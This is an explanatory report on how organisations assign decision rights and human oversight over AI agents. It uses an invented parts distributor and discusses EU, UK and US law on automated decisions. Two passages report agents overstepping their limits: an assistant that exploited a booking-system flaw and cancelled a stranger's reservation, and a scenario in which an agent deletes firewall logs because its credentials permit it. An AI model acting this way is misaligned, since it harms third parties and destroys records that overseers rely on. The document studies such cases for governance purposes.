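# Decision rights and human control over AI-supported operations in organisations

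## AI in day-to-day operations and the steps of a decision

A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make a given kind of decision, within stated limits. Every organisation assigns these rights, in writing or by habit: a shop assistant may refund a faulty kettle, a branch manager may hire a cashier, and only the board may sell the building. In an *AI-supported operation*, an AI system recommends, decides or acts as part of routine work. It might rank job applicants, grant a refund, release a payment or change a piece of software. The hardest questions about decision rights involve *AI agents*, which are AI systems that plan steps and use tools to change things outside themselves, such as records or payments. Someone has to settle which decisions stay with people, who may approve and carry out the rest, and who may stop the system when it goes wrong.

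It is hard to say how far organisations already let AI act alone, because surveys ask different questions. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 5% of the businesses that handle digitised data and use AI reported tools that make decisions without human involvement, rising to 8% among large ones. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 13.7% of AI-using businesses reported AI-based decision-making systems, a looser category, up from 5.7% a year earlier. Only 19.2% of Canadian businesses used AI, so this is between 2% and 3% of all businesses. Large companies are well ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% the year before, though this includes agents that wait for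 a person's approval.

This example uses a distributor of pumps, valves and heating parts with 150 employees. The company and all its figures are invented. Its AI agents handle 1,200 actions a day: 900 refunds to customers, 200 payments to suppliers and 100 changes to account records, such as a new delivery address or new bank details. Twelve clerks used to do this work, and four remain. The agents run on a model that the distributor rents from an AI supplier.

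### One supplier payment, step by step

Dividing a decision into steps makes it easier to say which part an AI system has taken over. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) distinguishes four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the outcome. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research that draws on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies, adds an earlier step called framing, which means defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. For operational work, it is convenient to combine the two schemes into six steps: framing, gathering facts, recommending, approving, executing and checking the result.

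Suppose a supplier sends the distributor an invoice for €8,400, for 42 pumps at €200 each. The finance director framed the decision long before, by setting a rule that the company pays by the due date for whatever it ordered and received, and disputes the rest. The payment agent gathers the facts. It reads the invoice and finds the order for 42 pumps and the warehouse record, which shows that 40 arrived. It recommends paying €8,000 and querying the other €400. The finance manager looks at the three documents and approves. The agent then executes the decision by instructing the bank and marking the invoice as part-paid. On Friday a bookkeeper checks the result by comparing the bank statement with the ledger.

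The AI held three of the six steps here. Nothing about the invoice forces that split, and the table sets it beside two others.

| Step | The pump invoice | AI as assistant | AI prepares and pays | AI as gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Pay only for what the company ordered and received | Person | Person | Person |
| Gathering facts | 42 pumps on the invoice, 40 in the warehouse | AI | AI | Person |
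| Recommending | Pay €8,000, query €400 | AI | AI | Person |
| Approving | Yes or no to the €8,000 | Person | Person | AI |
| Executing | Instruct the bank | Person | AI | Person |
| Checking the result | Compare bank statement and ledger | Person | Person | AI |

A fraud filter that passes or blocks what a clerk has prepared works roughly as the last column describes. Even the framing of a decision can pass to the AI. An agent might go through two years of disputes with suppliers and propose that the distributor stop querying differences under €50. If the finance director approves this without much scrutiny, the AI has in effect framed every small discrepancy that comes afterwards. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a study of supply chains, describes the same shift in general terms. In its scheme, the goal stays with a person at every level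 of autonomy, but at the higher levels the agent takes over interpreting it.

The same software can also perform different steps of a decision at different times. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for running a mine with AI agents that each have three settings. An agent can suggest an action and leave the decision to the human dispatcher, act once the dispatcher has approved, or act alone within a set of reversible actions that people authorised in advance. The mine can choose the setting separately for each agent and each class of situation, so knowing that it uses AI for dispatching is not enough to tell who makes a given decision.

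The early steps also matter more than they seem to. The finance manager who approves €8,000 relies on the agent having found the right warehouse record. If it picked up last month's delivery by mistake, her approval is worthless, even though she gave it in good faith. Trumpler and colleagues therefore count interpreting and ranking information as delegated authority in itself, even where the agent executes nothing.

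### What a system can do and what it may do

Two of the six steps need their own terms because most arguments about control concern them. *Approval authority* is the right to say that a proposed action may go ahead. *Execution authority* is the right, and the technical means, to carry an action out. In the pump example, the finance manager has approval authority and the payment agent has execution authority. A *reserved decision* is one that only a person may make, whatever the AI recommends. For example, the distributor might reserve the decision to accept a new supplier. An agent could still collect the company's registration papers and credit history and recommend acceptance, but a person would have to make the decision.

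These statements all describe what somebody *may* do, which is different from what a system *can* do. People easily confuse the two when a system performs well. The distributor's payment agent can pay €80,000 as easily as €8,000, since the bank's interface accepts either number, but whether it may do so depends on the rules set by someone with the right to decide. Trumpler and colleagues similarly distinguish authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. They also scored the autonomy of AI agents in the beer distribution game, a standard supply chain simulation, and found only a weak link between the score and costs. More autonomy helped the firms far up the chain and hurt those closer to the customer. This is one simulation, but it gives some reason to doubt that an agent's greater capability justifies giving it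 a wider decision right.

Problems arise when an AI agent has the technical access to do things it has no right to do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its credentials allow it to, although nobody gave the agent or the insider the right to delete them.

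The mining prototype has a milder version of this weakness. Its design sends irreversible and safety-critical actions to a person, but only the autonomy setting currently enforces this. The independent layer of safety rules that would catch a wrong setting is in the reference design but not yet in the prototype.

### The older practices

Organisations divided up decisions long before AI, and most now try to apply the same methods to their AI agents. The most familiar is the schedule of delegated authority, a written table that lists kinds of decision, the roles that may make them, and a money limit for each role. In the distributor's invented schedule, a clerk may approve a supplier payment of up to €1,000, the finance manager up to €25,000, and the finance director up to €250,000. Anything larger goes to the board. Such schedules usually forbid splitting one purchase into several smaller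 ones, since that is the obvious way to get around a limit.

A second practice is to have one person prepare the work and another approve it. Bankers call this the four-eyes principle. It catches honest mistakes, because the second person looks at the figures afresh, and it makes dishonesty harder, because the first person needs an accomplice.

Separation of duties applies the same idea to a whole process. A company assigns ordering, receiving, paying and bookkeeping to different people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. A clerk who could both add suppliers and pay them could invent a supplier and send it money. If the same clerk also reconciled the bank statement, the fraud might go undetected for years.

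Fama and Jensen explain why arrangements like these survive. In a large organisation, the people who initiate and implement decisions mostly don't bear the financial consequences, so they may act against the interests of those who do. The remedy is to deny them sole control over ratification and monitoring. Fama and Jensen make an exception for small firms where one or two people own the business and have all the relevant knowledge. Splitting the steps there isn't worthwhile, because the owners bear the losses from their own bad decisions.

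Fama and Jensen's paper is about people, but their reasoning also applies to AI agents. An agent that has read every invoice, order and delivery note often has the most detailed knowledge of a payment, which by their reasoning is a good reason to let it initiate and implement the payment. But the agent bears none of the loss, so the exception for owners can't apply to it, and ratification and monitoring belong elsewhere.

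### Where the old assumptions fail

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that governance built for human actors does not always carry over to AI agents. The older practices can fail because they rely on facts about people that nobody needed to write down.

A money limit caps the damage from one decision, and the pace of human work caps the number of decisions. A clerk with a €1,000 limit who makes 50 payments in a day can do at most €50,000 of harm that day. An AI agent with the same limit and a faulty rule might send 5,000 payments in an hour, each within the limit, for a total of up to €5 million if the account held that much.

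The schedule also works only if there are few enough actions for a second person to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps and results faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and that people who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents, so it is uncertain how strongly the argument applies to a finance office. At two minutes per check, however, reviewing the distributor's 1,200 daily actions would take 40 hours, which would fill an eight-hour day for five people, and the distributor has only four clerks.

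A clerk who approves a false invoice knows she can lose her job or go to court. Monitoring in Fama and Jensen's sense includes rewards, and presumably penalties, which do not influence a payment agent as they do a clerk. Where several agents work on one payment, it may also be unclear which of them went wrong. The Directorate's guidance describes a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents each make a small part of a decision, and the scattered logs make it hard to explain the outcome or assign responsibility. One way to address this is to make a named person accountable for the operation from the start. MIT CISR reports that One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty agents running in early 2026, deploys none without a named business owner who is accountable for its results. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the chief financial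 officer. In what follows, the *owner* is the named person who answers for the results of one AI-supported operation.

The four-eyes principle also assumes that the two reviewers judge independently. If one agent prepares a payment and a second approves it, and both run on the same model, they may well misread the same invoice in the same way without colluding. The Directorate and its partners recommend giving separate functions to separate agents, and accept approval by several agents for actions of moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well.

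### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

A person can oversee an agent before it acts, while it acts, or afterwards. The Directorate's guidance recommends building all three into an agent's workflow.

In the first mode, the agent waits for a person to approve each action. Most people picture this when they hear "human in the loop", though in practice the phrase covers several kinds of involvement. Only this mode can prevent a particular error, but it also takes the most time, as the 40 hours show.

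A person who monitors watches the agents at work and can interrupt them, but the agents don't wait for the person. At the distributor, the agents take one action every 24 seconds on average, so the person watches for patterns, such as a run of refunds to the same address, more than they judge single cases. Monitoring helps when some time passes between the first sign of trouble and the harm. If refunds go out in a batch at five o'clock, the person has an afternoon to notice a problem, whereas an instant bank transfer leaves almost no time.

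Reviewing actions afterwards takes the least time. A bookkeeper might pick 60 of yesterday's 1,200 actions at random each morning and check them properly, which takes two hours at the same two minutes each. She can take her time and will probably notice a recurring mistake, but she can't prevent anything that has already happened. The guidance pairs auditing with reversibility for this reason. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct the next day, whereas money sent to a fraudster's account usually can't be recovered. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and supplier payments hardly fit that description.

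Products on the market mix the modes, sometimes in ways the buyer would not have chosen. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 deployed agents. Three tools for programmers ask for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four agents that operate a web browser ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and five agents offer a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live. Six products for businesses, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, let a company build agents that often start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, and then run with no person involved during the task. A company that builds its refund agent on such a product without adding controls of its own can only review the agent's decisions afterwards, and that review may not happen.

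## Finding the decisions that the law keeps for people

An organisation can choose most of the decisions it reserves for people, but it should start with those set by law. These come mainly from data protection, AI, health insurance and company law. Some rules forbid a company to leave a decision to a machine, while others allow it as long as the person affected can have a human review the case. The EU's AI Act instead mostly requires competent people to oversee certain systems, whether a person or a machine makes the individual decisions.

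The search should begin with what the AI does, because the type of software matters little. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act has no legal definition of an agent. Which rules apply depends on the agent's field, the kinds of action it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The paper advises companies that build agents to list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person. A company that only uses agents can make the same list. The software that refunds €60 to one of the distributor's customers would fall under much stricter rules if someone gave it job applications to process.

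### The EU rule on fully automated decisions

The most general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The law firm Noerr summarises it as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody objects.

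Article 22 protects human beings, so it doesn't apply when the distributor's agent disputes an invoice from a limited company, but it may well apply when an agent refuses trade credit to a self-employed plumber. The decision's effect also has to be serious. Losing a job opportunity or a loan qualifies, but a wrongly refused €60 refund probably doesn't.

The exceptions allow a company to automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

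Most disputes about Article 22 concern the word "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, for example by hiring someone just to click "confirm". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

### When a score is already the decision

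The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The case concerned a woman in Germany whose bank refused her a loan. The bank had relied on a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, that estimated how likely she was to meet her payments. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her only a general description. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

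The court disagreed. As Noerr reports, it read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It also considered how banks used the scores. An insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank could point to an employee who had signed the refusal, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was produced, could say it had decided nothing. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract.

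Many AI recommendations resemble SCHUFA's score. A supplier that sells fraud scores, applicant rankings or tenant ratings can legally be the decision-maker, even if its contract describes the output as advice. A customer that follows the output nearly every time can't assume that an employee's signature makes the decision a human one.

However, the court didn't say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court's argument about a gap also concerned three parties (the agency, the bank and the applicant). That gap doesn't arise when one company both runs the AI and makes the final decision, because the company holds all the information. The older requirement of meaningful human involvement still applies to that company, and a court would have little reason to treat it more leniently for producing its scores in-house.

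### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU digital laws. The new wording would set out when automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision.

Critics saw this as a change of principle. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, wrote that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

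The member states have partly sided with the critics. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a draft from April, describes a text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but makes the contract exception easier to use through an explanatory recital. Automation could count as necessary for a contract even if it were not the only way to make the decision. A lender could then automate decisions on small loans even if its staff could assess them, but applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

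None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions will follow. A company designing a process today has to work with the existing Article 22.

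### The British replacement

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A British company may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old kind of prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as answers to a health questionnaire.

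The Act also addresses the dispute about "solely" by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act sets no minimum time or list of tasks, but ministers may specify in regulations whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

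The two systems therefore require human involvement at different points when a job applicant is rejected. Under the EU rule, the company normally needs a person to be involved before it sends the rejection. In Britain, it can often send the rejection first, and a person has to look at the case if the applicant asks. Under the British rule, a human then decides only the cases of applicants who know they can complain and do so.

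### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they make the final decision. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

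The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In any particular case, they must be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, and they need a stop button or similar means of halting the system safely. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

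Article 26(2) requires the company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the task. A junior clerk who understands the system but isn't allowed to overrule it doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a director who can overrule it but has never learned what its scores mean. The article also requires the deployer to keep the system's logs and to suspend the system if it presents a risk.

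Neither article requires a person to approve every output. An overseer could meet the Act's requirements by monitoring automated decisions, as long as she can intervene. The main exception concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor with a list of banned fans, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match before the stadium acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider the check disproportionate.

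In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to delay these duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment also relaxed the general duty to make staff "AI literate". Companies must now take measures to support literacy but needn't guarantee a particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the more specific competence and training duties in Article 26(2) remain. A general training video will therefore not be enough for the people who oversee a high-risk system.

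According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules also exempt stand-alone systems that are on the EU market before 2 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A company that buys an applicant-ranking tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without the Article 26(2) duties. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such grace period and applies to the tool from the first day.

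### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states have their own rules. California's are the most detailed on what a human has to do. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

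A business stays outside these rules if its decisions have real human involvement, which the regulations define by three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the human review is inadequate, the business may still use the technology, but it must give people notice beforehand, explain on request how the technology worked in their case and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a business may refuse opt-outs if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The consequences of inadequate review are much milder than in the EU, where it can make the decision unlawful.

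California is far stricter about medical care. Since January 2025, a health insurer or health plan may not let an AI system or other software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do this, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. These are fully reserved decisions, but the law doesn't stop software from approving a treatment, since a wrongful approval costs the insurer money rather than putting the patient's health at risk, as a wrongful denial may.

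Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before its main duties took effect. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those on employment, housing and lending. It can therefore apply to a tool that only advises a manager, even if the manager's own work would exempt the same tool from California's rules. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

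### What a board cannot delegate

Company law reserves decisions for a different reason, to protect shareholders and creditors, who need to know which people answer for the company. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, and the board must manage the business or direct those who do. The board itself has to approve a merger agreement before the shareholders vote on it. In Britain, the directors must approve the annual accounts, and the Companies Act 2006 requires each of them to exercise independent judgement.

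Boards delegate nearly all their other work, but they keep the duty to supervise. After a trader's losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the English High Court held that directors may delegate tasks to people they trust but must understand the business well enough to oversee them. Delaware's courts require a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to the board. These cases concerned human subordinates, but there seems to be little reason for directors to have a weaker duty to supervise an AI agent that makes payments than a trader.

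Directors may read an analysis written by an AI system, but adopting it without forming their own view is risky. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It refers to people and committees, so directors who rely directly on an AI system's report can't be sure of the same protection. It would be safer for an officer to check the report and present it as her own.

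### The distributor's list

The invented distributor can now go through its own decisions. For this exercise it operates in the EU.

| Decision | Main rule | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €60 to a private customer | Article 22 probably doesn't apply, as the effect is too small | No |
| Pay an incorporated supplier | Article 22 doesn't protect companies | No |
| Refuse trade credit to a self-employed plumber | Article 22; probably high-risk under the AI Act | Yes, unless an exception applies |
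| Reject a job applicant | Article 22; high-risk under the AI Act | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Approve the annual accounts | Company law | Yes, the directors |

Nearly all of the agents' 1,200 daily actions belong in the first two rows. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar result in their survey of common uses of agents. They class recruitment agents as high-risk, but customer service and accounting agents become high-risk mainly when they help assess someone's creditworthiness.

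The list still needs to be checked again for unusual cases. One of the distributor's suppliers might be a self-employed driver whose rent depends on a €3,000 payment. If the agent flags that payment as possible fraud and blocks it for six weeks, the effect on her could be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The distributor could have a clerk review every blocked payment to an individual, which would add perhaps two cases a week.

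### A manager who confirms a ranking

Hiring is the hardest case on the list. Suppose the distributor advertises for a warehouse supervisor and receives 180 applications. An AI system scores and ranks them. The hiring manager sees the names and scores of the top ten, spends 12 minutes on them and clicks "confirm". The system invites those ten to interviews and sends rejections to the other 170.

The decisions that matter under Article 22 are the 170 rejections. The manager had the authority to change them, but she never looked at those applicants. Even if she had spread her 12 minutes over all 180 people, each would have received only four seconds. A low rank led to rejection every time, an even closer link than the one between SCHUFA's scores and the banks' refusals. If an outside supplier produced the ranking, the supplier might have made an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling. If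 the distributor ran the system itself, the manager's click would probably not meet the requirement of meaningful involvement.

The exceptions offer little help. According to the 2018 guidelines, a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist, but 180 applications is far fewer. Consent is also a weak basis, because an applicant who needs a job can hardly refuse freely. The distributor would risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

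The manager could instead read all 180 applications, with the ranking beside them. At three minutes each, this takes nine hours. If she understands what the scores measure, is allowed to move anyone up or down, and can give her own reasons for the rejections, the distributor has a good case that she made the decisions. The ranking may still save her time, for example by putting the strongest candidates first.

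Suppose the distributor opens a branch in Los Angeles and is large enough for the California Consumer Privacy Act to apply. The manager who spends 12 minutes on the top ten fails the second of California's three conditions, since she hasn't reviewed the relevant information about the other 170. The distributor must then comply with the rules on notice and access. It may not have to offer an opt-out, because hiring tools that only assess how well someone would do the job are exempt from this requirement if they work for this purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The manager who reads every application probably meets all three conditions, in which case these rules don't apply to the tool.

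The two legal tests could still give different results for the careful manager. Suppose that in this hiring round and each of the next five, she reads everything and invites exactly the ten people the AI ranked highest. California's conditions concern what she knows, examines and may change, so her agreement with the ranking shouldn't matter by itself. In the EU, someone could argue that she "draws strongly" on the score. The distributor would have to reply that she reached the same result independently, which is hard to show without notes made at the time.

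Under the AI Act, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk whether or not a person makes the final choice, so her diligence doesn't change its classification. Once the high-risk rules apply to the tool, the distributor must ensure that its overseers have the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires. California's rules against employment discrimination also apply to tools that only help a person decide.

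### Whether a signature is enough

Companies that rely on a formal sign-off have some reasonable arguments. Article 22 uses the word "solely", and in ordinary language a decision that a person signs isn't solely automated. A signature also makes it clear who is responsible. A test based on how much thought the signer gave each case is hard for companies to plan around and for regulators to check. The rate at which people follow the AI is also an ambiguous measure, because careful and careless reviewers will both agree with a very accurate score in, say, 98 cases out of 100.

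The argument against accepting a formal sign-off is that any company could then avoid the rule by employing one person to click a button, which would make the protection worthless. In a well-known example that predates current AI systems, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had signed off on 300,000 denied claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figures are right, a licensed physician formally made every denial, but nobody could have read a patient's file in that time. This would not satisfy California's law on medical necessity, which requires the clinician to consider the patient's history and circumstances.

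Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but two years later the appeal court found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic and that Article 22 applied. The case depended on whether Uber's review team had any real influence on the outcome.

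In the EU, a person's signature alone is generally not enough to make a decision count as human. Under the 2018 guidelines, the SCHUFA ruling and the Amsterdam appeal, what determined the decision matters more than its form. Britain and California have written similar requirements into their rules. It remains unsettled how much involvement is enough, particularly when an honest reviewer is influenced by the AI's recommendation. In experiments, reviewers have often followed biased rankings even though they were free to depart from them. Such a reviewer may have the time, knowledge and authority that the rules require and still contribute very little to the decision.

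The AI Act leaves more room for a formal approach because Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. A system could comply even if its overseers never overrode anything. Compliance is harder to judge for AI agents, because a person may see only the last of many steps. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They argue that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

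A company that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence about the review, such as what the reviewer could see, how long she had, whether she was allowed to disagree without asking her superior, and what happened when she disagreed. For the warehouse job, a short note of the manager's reasons for each rejection would be better evidence than 180 time-stamped clicks.

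## Sorting the remaining decisions by what an error would cost

The distributor is legally free to choose how to handle nearly all of its agents' 1,200 daily actions. For each type of action, it can let the agent act alone, require a person's approval, or reserve the decision for a person. The choice depends mainly on how much damage an error would do, who would bear it and whether anyone could repair it.

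Most single actions by AI agents look harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The agents all ran on Anthropic's own models, which also labelled the calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

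Whole pieces of work look riskier. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot by how reversible the task was, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do. The model rated 56% of the conversations with a task to assess as at least "consequential", meaning the task affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could cost the organisation a lot. The researchers checked each rating scheme against human labels on only ten conversations, so the exact share is uncertain.

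These studies differ in the uses of AI they cover and in what they count. An agent negotiating a contract might read forty documents, which harms nobody, and then send one email that commits the company. If the company classified whole agents, it would treat all forty-one steps alike, but classifying every click would take too long. It is more practical to classify types of decision, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

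### What makes an error expensive

The loss from an error often differs from the amount of the transaction. If the payment agent pays a regular supplier's €8,000 invoice twice, the supplier will probably credit the second payment, and the distributor loses an hour of a bookkeeper's time. Entering a wrong delivery address costs nothing in itself but could send €20,000 worth of valves to an abandoned building site. It therefore makes sense to consider a bad but plausible outcome as well as the usual one.

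An error is reversible only if somebody can undo its effects without excessive expense or effort. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change to a record may be hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

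Ambiguity makes errors more likely and harder to recognise. Either 40 pumps arrived or 42 did, but reasonable people can disagree about whether to refund a loyal customer whose pump failed a week after the warranty ended. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents hand over tasks, distinguishes how easily someone can verify a result from how far success is a matter of preference. If a delivery note is missing, a phone call to the warehouse may establish how many pumps arrived. More data cannot determine how generous the company wants to be, so someone with the authority to set policy has to decide that first.

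How soon an error would show also matters. An underpaid supplier will phone within a week or two. A customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed will probably keep quiet, and the company may notice only when someone compares refunds with returned goods at the end of the quarter. Errors in an outsider's favour therefore need active checks, even if each one is small.

An agent that misinterprets a rule may repeat the mistake in every similar case, so the number of actions affected by one error also matters. Errors can also spread from one step to the next. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to reorder far too much or too little.

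### A gym booking that harmed a stranger

An organisation that considers only its own losses will overlook errors that harm outsiders. Even a trivial task can cause such harm, as a case from Australia that became public in August 2026 shows. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

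The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that the man hadn't explicitly approved this method and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The gym's staff may have been able to restore the stranger's place, but the stranger would first have had to notice the loss and complain.

Hardly anyone would have classed a gym booking as risky, since little money was at stake and the man's wish was clear. The Directorate's usual advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would probably not have stopped him. The case better fits its other recommendation, that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve other users or outside services.

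The harm came from the action the agent chose, which was hard to predict from the task. The distributor should therefore also consider what an agent could do to reach its goal. For example, a refund agent that can edit customer accounts might close a complaint by deleting it.

### The MIT CISR matrix

MIT CISR's briefing on decision rights sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determines the answer) and risk (the consequences of a wrong decision, including the size of the loss and how hard it is to reverse). Combining the two gives four classes, which the briefing illustrates with One NZ, the New Zealand telecommunications company.

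| Class | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended approach | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, with a person watching for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Automate within set limits, with people handling exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let people experiment with AI and revise the results | Generating campaign ideas |
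| Strategic | High | High | A person leads, supported by AI analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ uses an agent to turn marketers' requests into database queries, which has cut the time needed to select an audience by 60%. The marketers still review each selection before a campaign starts, although the decision is routine, and they may give the agent more freedom as their confidence grows.

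AI agents resolve more than 60% of the questions that customers ask in One NZ's app. The company concluded that having a person respond to every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. But its leaders set one fixed rule, that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. They use this rule to decide which interactions need a person, and they try each agent on a small group of customers first.

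The class of a decision can change as a company gives its agents more to do. One NZ's marketing teams first used agents to create content, which people could correct before anyone outside the company saw it. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR describes this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. In the network, where people are supposed to lead, One NZ has also gradually introduced more automation that runs without them. MIT CISR doesn't explain which decisions the network agents now make alone.

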